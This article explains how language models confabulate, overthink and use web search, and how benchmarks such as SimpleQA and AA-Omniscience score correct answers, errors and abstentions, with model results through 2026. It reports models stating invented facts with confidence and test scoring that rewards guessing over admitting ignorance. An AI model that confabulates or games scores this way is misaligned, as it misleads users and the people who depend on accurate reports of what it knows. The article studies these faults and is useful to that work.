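# How confabulation, overthinking and web search use differ across frontier language models, and how to measure them

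## What are confabulation and overthinking, and what is being compared?

Confabulation and overthinking are two common faults of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model confabulates when it states made-up content as fact. It overthinks when it keeps reasoning after that has stopped improving the answer. Web search affects both, because a model that looks up a fact has less reason to guess or deliberate. Models from different companies differ in all three respects. A single model also varies when its settings change, which is a large part of why comparisons are hard.

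A question about an obscure fact can involve confabulation, overthinking and web search. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three popular models: "What was the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation?" Kalai, the paper's first author, works at OpenAI. The correct answer is *Probabilistic and On-line Methods in Machine Learning* (2001), but a model without web access can give it only if it can recall the title from training. A model can respond in at least four ways. The invented titles below are real outputs from May 2025, and the other responses are illustrations.

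- A correct answer after a search. The model sends a query to a search engine, opens the title page and gives the right title, with Carnegie Mellon University and 2001.
- An invented answer. GPT-4o, in ChatGPT, gave "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and dated it 2002. DeepSeek's R1 gave "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", Harvard, 2005. Meta's Llama 4 Scout gave "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games", MIT, 2007. None of them searched the web.
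- An admission of ignorance: "I don't know the title. The university library's catalogue should have it."
- A very long deliberation. The model generates thousands of words of working: Kalai's later papers, likely supervisors, a candidate title, a doubt about the candidate, another candidate. Then it searches, or invents a title, or declines.

The long deliberation can lead to any of the other three outcomes. R1 is a reasoning model, so its Harvard thesis presumably came after some deliberation too. One response can show both confabulation and overthinking, because confabulation describes the answer and overthinking describes the process that led to it.

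Length alone doesn't make overthinking, either. If the title isn't in the model's memory, no amount of reasoning will bring it back, but a little reasoning may still be well spent if it leads to a search or to "I don't know". The rest is waste. Worse is harmful overthinking, in which the model reaches the correct title and then abandons it. (Researchers draw the line between useful and useless reasoning in several ways.)

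### Confabulation and abstention

The term "confabulation" comes from medicine, where it describes the false accounts that some patients with brain damage give to fill gaps in memory, with no intent to deceive (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026, *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*). Most of the machine learning literature uses "hallucination" instead, though Kalai and colleagues concede that hallucination in language models differs fundamentally from the human perceptual experience.

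Healthy people can also make up an answer when asked a question they can't answer. Psychologists call this provoked confabulation, and *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) describes a protocol for collecting such answers. In one, about the rules for an American retirement account, the respondent made up a flat 15% withdrawal tax and compulsory payouts from age 65. The facts were wrong, but all the terms came from finance. The three dissertation titles are plausible in the same way. Each sounds like a machine learning thesis from a good university, and nothing in the wording gives a reader a reason to check it.

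A model can lack a fact that is on the public web because training on text adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, to predict the next piece of text well, rather than building a table of facts. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove that for arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern, the error rate after this first stage of training should be at least roughly the share of such facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least roughly 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training can reduce the error rate.

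Dissertations fit the bound badly. Academics list their publications in many places, so a title should recur, yet invented references are a well-known problem. The same article suggests that the cause could be a poor fit between model and task, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

Abstention means declining to answer or saying that one does not know. A model told to abstain when it doesn't know may still answer. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, told it to respond only if it knew, and got three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

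Some answers fall between abstaining and confabulating. For example, "I'm not sure, but maybe something about boosting" is wrong but hedged. Kim and colleagues count it as expressed uncertainty rather than confident error, because a confident error gives the reader no sign that it may be wrong. Of the 24 authors they surveyed, 23 thought that the two should be distinguished, but only four reported having done so in their own work.

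Kim and colleagues also use "confabulation" more narrowly than most. They rephrase a question that the model got wrong, without adding hints, and check whether any version produces the right answer. If one does, they call the error a semantic illusion, after a psychological effect in which people asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark tend to answer "two", even though they know it was Noah. They call the error confabulation only if the model gets every version wrong and never expresses uncertainty. This distinction helps in repairing a model, because rewording may fix a semantic illusion, while a real gap in knowledge probably requires outside information. But few studies rephrase their questions, so published scores rarely separate the two. The wider sense, which covers both, is therefore more practical for comparing models.

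### With a document and without one

The dissertation question is a closed-book question when the model must answer from memory. Summarizing a contract is a grounded task because the model has a document and must keep to it. Models can make up content in both kinds of task. To detect this, someone has to check a closed-book answer against the facts and a grounded answer against the document, which may itself be wrong.

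In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the supplied text says Google was founded in 2001, and the model answers 1998. The answer is true but misreports the text. Researchers call errors of this kind intrinsic and closed-book errors extrinsic, though they don't all define the terms the same way. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) judges extrinsic errors against the model's training data and treats truth about the world as a separate matter. Kalai and colleagues count any contradiction of the user's prompt as intrinsic. In their example, which involves no document, DeepSeek-V3 was asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK and answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, when the correct answer is 1. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) concludes that the choice of definition directly shapes what a benchmark, meaning a standard test, measures.

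Web search changes a question from one kind to the other. Once the model has opened a page, it has to report the page faithfully and judge whether to trust it. For example, Microsoft's website lists Kalai's thesis, with the same report number, under the title *Better Computers for Better People*. A model that found only this listing and repeated it would give the wrong title without having made anything up. So a search removes one source of error but adds two others, since the page may be wrong or the model may misread it.

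### Model, setting and product

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often short words or parts of longer ones. Most current models can generate reasoning tokens before or between the parts of the visible answer. According to OpenAI's developer guide to reasoning models, a response may use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. Developers can't read these tokens through OpenAI's programming interface, but they pay for them as output. If a developer caps the total number of tokens too low, the model can run out before any visible answer appears. A test that marks this blank response as a failure is measuring the effect of the cap rather than the model's ability to answer.

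The main control over all this is the effort setting. OpenAI's levels are none, minimal, low, medium, high, xhigh and max, although individual models accept only some of these. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has five levels, from low to max. Levels with the same name aren't equivalent across models. *Effort*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, describes effort as a signal to the model rather than a strict budget, and warns that a given level on Claude Sonnet 5.5 doesn't produce the same amount of thinking as on Sonnet 5. Defaults also differ between models. Claude Opus 5 defaults to high and Opus 5.5 to medium, so a developer who switches from one to the other without setting the effort level changes both the model and the effort.

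Reasoning levels are even harder to compare across companies. According to Docker's *Thinking / Reasoning*, documentation for software that passes requests to many companies' models, OpenAI's service rejects a level it doesn't support, while other services may convert it to something else or ignore it. A tester who requests "max" from every model may therefore not get it from all of them.

Effort affects tool use as well as reasoning. A tool is outside software, such as web search, that a model can call. The model generates a request, the surrounding program runs it, and the result is returned to the model as text. Claude makes fewer tool calls at lower effort, and Anthropic cautions that Claude Haiku 5.5, given long instructions for multi-step work, is more likely to skip a search at the low setting. A developer who lowers effort to reduce overthinking may therefore also get fewer searches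 and more answers from memory.

Developers who use a model through its programming interface (API) choose the version, the effort, the tools and most of the instructions. A chat product makes many of those choices for its users. It adds a system prompt, a set of instructions that users normally don't see. OpenAI can change a model's manner through the system prompt alone, and its *Model Release Notes* record a January 2026 update that made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. The product may also supply web search, and it may route questions, meaning that software picks which model handles each one. With GPT-5.5, ChatGPT's fast Instant mode could pass a question to the slower Thinking mode, and the user might see no sign of this when the reasoning was brief, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*. Many users found the routing opaque, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI overhauls ChatGPT's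 model selection*. OpenAI has since cut it back, and in most business and university workspaces Instant no longer moves up to a higher thinking level by itself, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits*.

Even without routing, the name on the screen may not identify the model that answered. The November 2026 version of OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* explains that choosing "GPT-6" gives a paying user GPT-6 Sol at most thinking levels and GPT-6 Astra at the Pro level. Users on the free plan get GPT-5.6 Luna. A subscriber on the $200 plan who uses up the weekly GPT-6 Pro allowance drops automatically to GPT-5.6 at medium thinking. Two people who report that "ChatGPT made something up" may therefore have used models from different generations.

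Researchers run into the same difficulty. For their 2026 article, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for (the Production Guild of Great Britain is one answer), and all three made up an answer. They list the OpenAI system as "GPT-5 (auto)", the setting in which ChatGPT chose between a fast answer and a reasoned one, so readers can't tell which kind of answer was wrong.

As of December 2026, most comparisons cover Claude, GPT, Google's Gemini, xAI's Grok, and a group of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run. The newest models in each Claude line are Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. OpenAI's current GPT models are Astra 6.2, Sol 6.2, Terra 6.1 and Luna 6. Gemini is in its fourth generation. The leading open-weight models include Kimi K3.1 Pro, DeepSeek and GLM from China, Mistral Large 4 from France, and Amazon's Ergo.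 How these open-weight models behave also depends on the host, because each company that runs a copy chooses its own instructions, tools and limits.

Older versions stay in use alongside new ones. Anthropic's help page for the Claude app lists eleven versions with an effort selector, most with five levels, so "Claude" could refer to any of about fifty combinations of version and effort level. A claim that Claude confabulates less than GPT has no definite meaning without the versions, effort settings, tools and date.

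### What one accuracy figure hides

Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly, so declining a question counts the same as getting it wrong. Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. The first gets 40 right and 55 wrong, and declines 5. The second gets 40 right and 10 wrong, and declines 50. Both have an accuracy of 40%, but someone who believed every answer would pick up 55 false beliefs from the first model and 10 from the second. When the first model gives an answer, it is right about 42% of the time, compared with 80% for the second. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language companion to the 2025 paper, gives a real example in which the model with slightly higher accuracy makes far more errors.

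The figure also leaves out how the model reached its answers. A model that gets 40 of 100 questions right scores 40% whether it recalled the answers, found them by searching the web, or spent 20,000 reasoning tokens on each. The first result reflects the model's memory and the second its use of search, while the third would cost far more than most users would want to pay.

Accuracy also affects how developers build models, because they use test scores to decide which version to release. When a wrong answer and a declined question both earn nothing, guessing can raise a model's score but can't lower it. Kalai and colleagues imagine a model that signals uncertainty whenever it should and an otherwise identical model that always guesses. The second would score higher on accuracy.

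## How do you score a model that can answer, guess or decline?

Most tests of factual recall grade a response as correct, wrong or not attempted, and some add a fourth grade for partially correct answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a recall test from the company Artificial Analysis, illustrates all four with a question about the heating value of coal coke, to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct. "25" is partially correct because it is accurate but less precise than required. "28.0" is wrong, and a reply that the model can't be certain without checking a source counts as not attempted.

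Here c is the number of correct answers, p the number of partial answers, i the number of incorrect answers, a the number of abstentions and N the total number of questions. The table applies the five common measures to three invented models, each with 100 questions and no partial answers.

| Measure | Formula | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, wrong, declined | c, i, a | 60, 36, 4 | 50, 5, 45 | 90, 9, 1 |
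| Accuracy | c / N | 60% | 50% | 90% |
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | i / N | 36% | 5% | 9% |
| Wrong answers as a share of attempts | i / (c + p + i) | 37.5% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| Hallucination rate | i / (p + i + a) | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Net score | 100 × (c − i) / N | 24 | 45 | 81 |

A and C have the same hallucination rate, although A gives four times as many wrong answers. The rate is calculated only from the questions a model failed to get right, which number 40 for A and 10 for C. It measures how often a model makes up an answer when it lacks one, which is nine times out of ten for both. The share of all questions answered wrongly is the better measure of how many false statements to expect.

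B and C have opposite habits, but one in eleven of the answers each gives is wrong. A user who saw only those answers would find the two equally reliable, and C answers almost twice as many questions as B.

The hallucination rate can also rise when a model improves. If B learned the answers to 40 of the 45 questions it had declined, it would have 90 correct, 5 wrong and 5 declined. It would make no new errors, but its rate would go from 10% to 50%.

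Partial answers add zero to the net score but count in the denominator of the hallucination rate. If ten of A's wrong answers were only rounded too coarsely, regrading them as partial would cut A's hallucination rate from 90% to 65% and raise its net score from 24 to 34.

A model that declined every question would get a net score of 0, which would have ranked it fourth among the 36 models in the 2025 paper, as Jackson and colleagues acknowledge. In practice, the model that declined most often still attempted 42% of the questions.

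### When a guess pays

Suppose a model's best answer has a chance q of being right. A correct answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs L points. The expected score from answering is then

q − (1 − q) × L

and this is above zero only if q is greater than L / (1 + L). With no penalty, L is 0, so any answer with the slightest chance of being right beats declining. With a penalty of 1, as in the net score, a guess pays only above 50% confidence. To put the threshold at some other level t, a tester charges t / (1 − t) points per error, which is the rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed in 2025. A threshold of 75% needs a penalty of 3, and one of 90% needs a penalty of 9. (The 2025 paper prints 2 for the 75% case, but its own formula gives 3.)

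The size of the penalty can change which model scores higher. A beats B on accuracy, by 60 to 50, but the two tie when the penalty is about a third of a point per error. At a penalty of 3, B has 35 points and A has −48. No penalty is right for every use. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, a made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a made-up weight limit for a lift.

### SimpleQA and the F-score

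The best-known test with a grade for declining is SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in late 2024. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how it was built. Human trainers wrote short questions with a single answer that wouldn't change over time, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). They kept a question only if at least one of four responses from OpenAI's own models, mostly versions of GPT-4, got it wrong. A second trainer then answered it without seeing the first trainer's answer, and the team kept the question only if the two agreed. That left 4,326 questions. As a check, a third trainer answered 1,000 of them, and the team estimated from the disagreements that about 3% of the questions were flawed, for example because they had two defensible answers.

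Wei and colleagues summarized the results in an F-score, the harmonic mean of accuracy and the share of attempts that were correct. In the notation above, with no partial grade, it is

F = 2c / (2c + 2i + a)

"Measuring short-form factuality in large language models" notes that a model can always raise its expected F-score by guessing when it is more than 50% sure. Guessing can also help when the model is less sure. A declined question adds 1 to the F-score's denominator and an attempt adds 2, while a correct attempt also adds 2 to the numerator. On a long test, guessing therefore raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right exceeds half the model's F-score. For example, a model with an F-score of 40% gains from guesses it is only 21% sure of.

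The first results show that models with similar F-scores can have very different error rates. GPT-4o got 38.2% right and 60.8% wrong, and declined 1%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) got 28.9% right and 36.1% wrong, and declined 35%. Their F-scores were 38.4 and 35.0, but their net scores were −22.6 and −7.2.

To avoid the loophole, Wei and colleagues suggested a fixed penalty for errors, and Jackson and colleagues based their net score on this idea. With a penalty of 9, no model in the 2024 paper would have scored above zero.

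### Why models guess: the argument of Kalai and colleagues

The argument covers why a model makes things up right after its first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text, and why later training hasn't stopped it.

The first half turns a question about writing into a question about sorting. Take all plausible texts and divide them into a valid set V and an error set E. Now set a test in which half the items are valid texts from the training data and half are errors picked at random, and the task is to tell which is which. Any language model can take this test, because it assigns each text a probability. Count a text as "valid" if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

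error rate in generation ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − |V|/|E| − δ

The last two terms are usually small. Each person has one correct birthday and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is tiny. The term δ measures calibration in a weak sense, as the gap between the total probability the model gives to texts above the threshold and the share of real training text among them. Training to predict text pushes this gap towards zero, because a model with a gap could improve its predictions just by rescaling its probabilities.

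The proof considers two ways a model can fail at sorting. It may accept an error, which means it gives that error a fairly high probability and will sometimes write it. Or it may reject a valid text because it gives that text too little probability. If δ is small, the missing probability goes to other texts below the threshold. Nearly all of those are errors, since errors far outnumber valid texts.

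So we would expect a model to make things up wherever true statements are hard to tell from false ones. Misspellings are easy to detect because spelling follows patterns. Counting letters is hard for a model that processes text in multi-letter tokens, though the reasoning model R1 can do it by spelling the word out first. Birthdays are hard for any model because nothing about a person's name predicts the date.

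For facts of this last kind, the bound given earlier applies, based on the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. The idea comes from Alan Turing, who estimated the chance that the next item sampled would be new as the fraction of the sample made up of items seen exactly once. If many birthdays appear once, many others probably never appear, and a calibrated model will invent dates for those. The formal bound subtracts corrections from the seen-once share, and these shrink as the data grow. The main correction is about 12 percentage points with a million training examples and about 1.5 with 100 million. For national capitals, which appear often, the seen-once share is roughly zero, so the bound implies no minimum error rate, and models do in fact rarely get them wrong.

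Kalai and colleagues also argue that a test rewards guessing if it treats declining like a wrong answer. They examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave some, but its rubric may rate an admission of ignorance below a fair answer that contains invented content. Methods that reduce confabulation but somewhat lower accuracy therefore tend to look worse when developers compare scores.

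Kalai and colleagues (2026) tested this last step on SimpleQA, with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 at their default settings. They added a simple check against confabulation, in which the model answers twice and declines if its answers disagree. The check lowered accuracy but raised the net score for all four models, so a developer who went by accuracy would reject it. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 71% to 61% while its net score rose from 43 to 52, and Grok 4's accuracy fell from 49% to 36% while its net score rose from 2 to 21.

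Their remedy is to state the scoring rule in the question, which they call an open rubric. School exams have long done this, including the American SAT when it deducted points for wrong answers. With the rule stated, the check improved every model's score at every penalty tested, from 0 to 9. The zero-penalty test was slightly different. The model was told always to guess, so instead of declining, it picked the better of its two answers. Stating the penalties made the models decline more often, but not nearly enough. Without the check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than they would have scored by declining every question.

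### Objections and replies

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) holds that fundamental limits and flawed data guarantee some baseline rate of confabulation, which bad scoring then amplifies. Kalai and colleagues reply that errors are inevitable only in models straight from the first stage of training. A program that answered from a database and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never confabulate, but nobody would want it as a chatbot. Kalai and colleagues also cite theoretical work showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or give up part of the range of valid responses. The disagreement is over how low the confabulation rate can go in a model that is still useful, which neither side's theorems settle.

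Another dispute is about where the reward for guessing comes from. *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, an Astral Codex Ten blog essay, attributes it to training itself, where a lucky guess is rewarded, a wrong one isn't penalised, and models keep the habit afterwards. This simplifies next-word training, in which any probability a model gives to a wrong word leaves less for the right one. But later training may well reward guessing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* points to reward models, the programs that score a model's responses during training, some of which may favour confident and detailed answers whether or not they are true. If so, new rules for public leaderboards would leave part of the problem in place. The experiment with the consistency check doesn't settle the dispute, because it shows which version a developer who followed the scores would pick, but not how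 much of today's confabulation came about that way.

Kalai and colleagues argue that better search does not remove the incentive to guess. Some answers, such as an unlisted birthday, cannot be found, and accuracy scoring still favours a guess over declining when a search finds nothing.

They concede more on realism, since users hardly ever state a confidence threshold and a test without one is closer to ordinary use. The grades are also crude. A trivial error and a dangerous one both count as wrong, and a biography with one false date may count the same as one that is entirely false.

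### Measuring stated confidence

A model can also put a number on its confidence, and a tester can check the number. Wei and colleagues asked models for a best guess with a percentage attached, then sorted the answers into 15 bins by stated confidence. In a well-calibrated model, about 75% of the answers given with 75% confidence are right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

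Here n is the number of answers, n_b is the number in bin b, and the other two terms are the share of correct answers and the average stated confidence in that bin. Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 90% confidence, of which 45 are right, and 40 answers at 50% confidence, of which 16 are right. The gaps are 15 and 10 percentage points, and the weighted average is 13 points.

In the 2024 tests, the models' stated confidence rose with accuracy but was consistently too high. Wei and colleagues also measured confidence without relying on the model's own estimate. They asked each question 100 times and compared the frequency of the most common answer with its accuracy. OpenAI's o1-preview did best on this measure, with frequency and accuracy roughly equal.

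A low calibration error doesn't guarantee that a model's stated confidence is useful. A model that gets 40% of all questions right and states 40% confidence every time has an error of zero, but its stated confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to trust. Later training can also make a model less calibrated. Kalai and colleagues give the example of GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, but less so afterwards. They suggest testing a model's behaviour instead of its stated percentages, by giving it several confidence thresholds and checking whether it declines the questions on which its chance of being right falls below each one.

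### SimpleQA Verified

By 2025, flaws in SimpleQA were making it less useful. For example, 119 of its questions asked when various Colombian municipalities were founded. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Google cut the 4,326 questions to 1,000. The team first allowed only one question per source page (leaving 3,095) and removed near-duplicates (2,664). It then dropped questions whose source websites restrict AI companies' use of their pages (1,855), balanced the topics and types of answer (1,218), and discarded questions with conflicting sources (1,073). Finally, it removed questions that leading models all got right.

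The revised version also changes the grading. Many numerical answers now have an acceptable range, so 8,333 is accepted for a count of UN volunteers whose official figure is 8,282. A response that lists several possible answers without choosing one now counts as not attempted, whereas the original grading instructions counted it as wrong. The same response can therefore be an error on one version and an abstention on the other.

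The table gives results from September 2025 for seven of the 13 models tested, at default settings and without tools. The net scores, hallucination rates and shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published figures using the formulas above.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | F-score | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3% | 43.6% | 1.1% | 55.6 | 11.7 | 98% |
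| GPT-5 | 50.9% | 43.7% | 5.4% | 52.3 | 7.2 | 89% |
| GPT-4.1 | 39.8% | 59.5% | 0.7% | 39.9 | −19.7 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2% | 16.3% | 64.5% | 28.3 | 2.9 | 20% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 17.3% | 23.1% | 59.6% | 24.6 | −5.8 | 28% |
| o4-mini | 23.0% | 73.5% | 3.5% | 23.4 | −50.5 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.5% | 21.4% | 66.1% | 18.7 | −8.9 | 24% |

GPT-4.1 scores much higher than Claude Opus 4 on accuracy and F-score, but much lower on net score. GPT-5 Mini and o4-mini have similar F-scores, although o4-mini gave more than three times as many wrong answers.

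When the team had to drop some questions from a group, they preferred to keep those that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all got wrong. GPT-4o's F-score on the resulting set was 3.5 points lower than on the original SimpleQA, probably at least partly because of this selection. Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 each lost about 4 points, while Gemini 2.5 Pro gained half a point. Gemini 2.5 Pro led on the original test too, so the selection doesn't explain its first place.

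Scores have risen since. Google maintains the official leaderboard, and Google DeepMind (2025) reported in December that Gemini 3 Pro reached 72.1% accuracy, compared with 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures apply only to recall from memory. Haas and colleagues report that models with search get nearly everything right.

The research group Epoch AI uses the same 1,000 questions to measure just how much a model knows, not whether it declines appropriately. According to its *SimpleQA Verified* page, abstention interfered with that measurement. When given only the question, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 64%, compared with 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. So on August 27, 2026, Epoch began telling every model that this is a guessing game with no penalty for wrong answers. Among the models it retested, the average share of declined questions fell from 15% to under 1%,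 and Epoch retired the older scores.

Telling a model to guess can make a large difference to its accuracy. When Kalai and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.5 to make its best guess on the original SimpleQA, its accuracy rose from 37% to 46%, so some of its apparent ignorance was reluctance to answer. Epoch's newer scores are therefore a better guide to what a model remembers than accuracy on the bare question, but they can't show whether the model would have admitted ignorance without the instruction.

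## Which models make up answers when they do not know?

In AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis gives models the opposite instruction from Epoch's. It tells them that if they don't know an answer, or need more context or tools, it is better to say so than to get it wrong, so a model that makes up an answer does so despite being invited to decline. Artificial Analysis has run the test on new models since November 2025, so readers can compare each company's models across generations.

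The ranking has changed a lot since launch, when Anthropic's Claude models were the most willing to decline to answer and Google's Gemini models were among the least. By December 2026, two versions of Gemini 4 had a hallucination rate of 4%, while the figures for Claude Fable 5.2 imply a rate of about 57%. Even so, Fable has the highest net score, because it answers so many questions correctly that it rarely needs to decline.

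### How Artificial Analysis made the questions

Jackson and colleagues wanted questions that come up in skilled work rather than trivia. They chose six domains, which together account for 44% of American wages: business; health; law; software engineering; the humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics. The domains divide into 42 topics and, according to their launch article, 89 sub-topics, such as taxation and Python's data libraries.

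A program built on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the 6,000 questions. It took facts from official documentation and other well-recognized sources, and turned each into a question with a short, exact answer, such as a name, a date or a number. It then revised or discarded its drafts. One draft asked which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law. Many cases do, so the program narrowed the question to the Privy Council case decided in 2020. It discarded a draft asking when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified, because answering it requires having seen one particular web page. People reviewed and validated the results.

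Jackson and colleagues also tried each question on models from many laboratories and used the results to keep the set hard, aiming for questions that only an expert could answer. A model that invents answers to half of these questions therefore won't do so for half of what people ask it in a normal day. The scores are more informative for comparing models than for estimating how often a model invents answers in everyday use.

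Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that using GPT-5 to write the questions is a weakness. The wording may suit GPT-5 and related models better than others, a concern strengthened by GPT-5 tying for the highest accuracy at launch. The questions are also all in English, and many of the sources come from English-speaking countries.

A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, graded the answers at launch. Jackson and colleagues picked it because it agreed with human graders more closely than the three alternatives they tried. Its instructions contain a few rules that affect what the hallucination rate means:

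- A blank response or a refusal counts as not attempted, whatever the reason. If a safety filter blocks a medical question, the model gets the same credit as one that recognized a gap in its knowledge.
- A response that admits ignorance and then names two candidates also counts as not attempted.
- Version numbers must match exactly. "1.5" is wrong when the answer is NumPy 1.5.0, although few people would call that making something up.

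Each model answers the full set once. Jackson and colleagues repeated the whole test ten times on a sample of models and got almost identical scores, so luck on a single run isn't a serious problem.

### The first results, November 2025

Only three of the 36 models had a net score above zero. Claude Opus 4.1 came first with 4.8, followed by GPT-5.1 and Grok 4. The other 33 gave at least as many wrong answers as right ones.

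The table shows four of the models at launch. Asterisks mark figures calculated from the published accuracy and hallucination rate, and the last column excludes partial answers.

| Model (v1, November 2025) | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong per 100 questions | Net score | Right, as a share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | 48% | 31* | 4.8 | 54%* |
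| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39* | just above 0 | 50%* |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49* | −10* | 44%* |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16% | 26% | 22* | −6* | 42%* |

Grok 4 and GPT-5 each answered three more questions per 100 correctly than Opus 4.1, but Opus ranked first because it declined more of the questions it would have got wrong.

Haiku 4.5 had the lowest hallucination rate of any model in the launch results, less than a third of GPT-5's, but when it did answer, it was about as likely to be wrong as GPT-5. Haiku is a small model that had little knowledge of the facts tested, and it declined more than half of the questions. On hard questions, a user will get far fewer false answers from Haiku than from GPT-5, but has no more reason to trust the answers Haiku does give. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models of this kind suit systems with search tools, since a model that detects a gap in its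 knowledge can pass the question to one.

### Version 1.1 and the board of December 2026

Scores rose quickly during 2026, and Artificial Analysis replaced the question set in October. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists the changes. Version 1.1 has 3,000 questions, half as many as before. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become so easy that they no longer separated the models, along with the 600 it had published with the first version. It also added new questions and fixed those with errors or ambiguities. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna now grades the answers. Most models score lower on the new version because the easy questions are gone, and Artificial Analysis warns against directly comparing scores from the two versions.

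Publishing the questions in a memory test is risky because developers can train on them, deliberately or not. Version 1.1 has a new public set, and at launch there was no sign of models doing better on it than on the private questions. Across 86 models, net scores on the two sets had a correlation of 0.991, and the average difference was 0.2 points, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026).

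The next table gives the leaders on the December 2026 board. The asterisks again mark calculated figures.

| Model (v1.1, December 2026) | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | about 57%* | 67 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (xhigh) | 78% | about 59%* | 65 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (high) | 77% | about 57%* | 64 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | at most about 66%* | 4% | at most 64* |
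| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | at most about 66%* | 4% | at most 64* |

Fable's hallucination rate can be calculated from its accuracy and net score. At max effort, it answers 79 questions in 100 correctly and has a net score of 67, so it gets 79 − 67 = 12 wrong. It declines or only partially answers the other nine. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the 21 questions it doesn't answer correctly, which is 12 of 21, or 57%. Because the published scores are whole numbers, the true rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 63%.

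Answering from memory, Fable gives 12 false answers per 100 expert-level questions, which is a very good result. But when it doesn't know an answer, it is still slightly more likely to give a false one than to decline.

For Gemini 4, the scores set an upper limit on accuracy. Third place on net score is 64, so neither Gemini can be above that. With a hallucination rate of 4%, a model would pass 64 if its accuracy went much above 65%, so Argon and Carbon each failed to answer at least a third of the questions correctly. They declined or gave a partial answer to nearly all of those, and made at most about four errors per 100 questions, compared with Fable's 12.

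Which of the two is better depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If each wrong answer subtracts one point, Fable scores higher. If each subtracts three, Fable (max) scores 79 − 36 = 43 points, and Gemini 4 Argon would overtake it with an accuracy of only 49%.

Artificial Analysis combines the results differently in its Intelligence Index, an overall score for each model. The Index gives a weight of 10% to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to the share of failures that weren't wrong answers. Because the hallucination rate can rise when a model improves, a gain in knowledge can lower a model's Index score, which can't happen with the net score. If Fable learned the answer to one more question per 100 that it now declines, its accuracy would rise to 80% and its hallucination rate to 60%, and these two measures' contribution to its Index score would fall from 10.04 points to 10.00.

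When Anthropic's safety systems flag a request to Fable, its service passes the request to another Claude model. Artificial Analysis tests Fable with this "default fallback" switched on, so the scores reflect what customers get when they ask for Fable, including answers from the fallback model. For the first Fable 5, in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 took over on 9% of AA-Omniscience questions (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

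### How each company's models changed

Most of the changes between generations happened while version 1 was in use, so they can be compared on one set of questions. However, Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded its grader models in August, which could affect the comparison. Asterisks mark calculated figures.

| Model (v1) | Board or report from | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
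| Gemini 3 Pro | early 2026 | about 55%* | 88% | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | spring 2026 | about 55%* | about 50%* | 33 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (max) | September 2026 | at most about 59%* | 92% | at most about 21* |
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | September 2026 | at most about 63%* | 51% | at most 43* |
| Claude Opus 5 (max) | summer 2026 | 61% | about 62%* | 37 |
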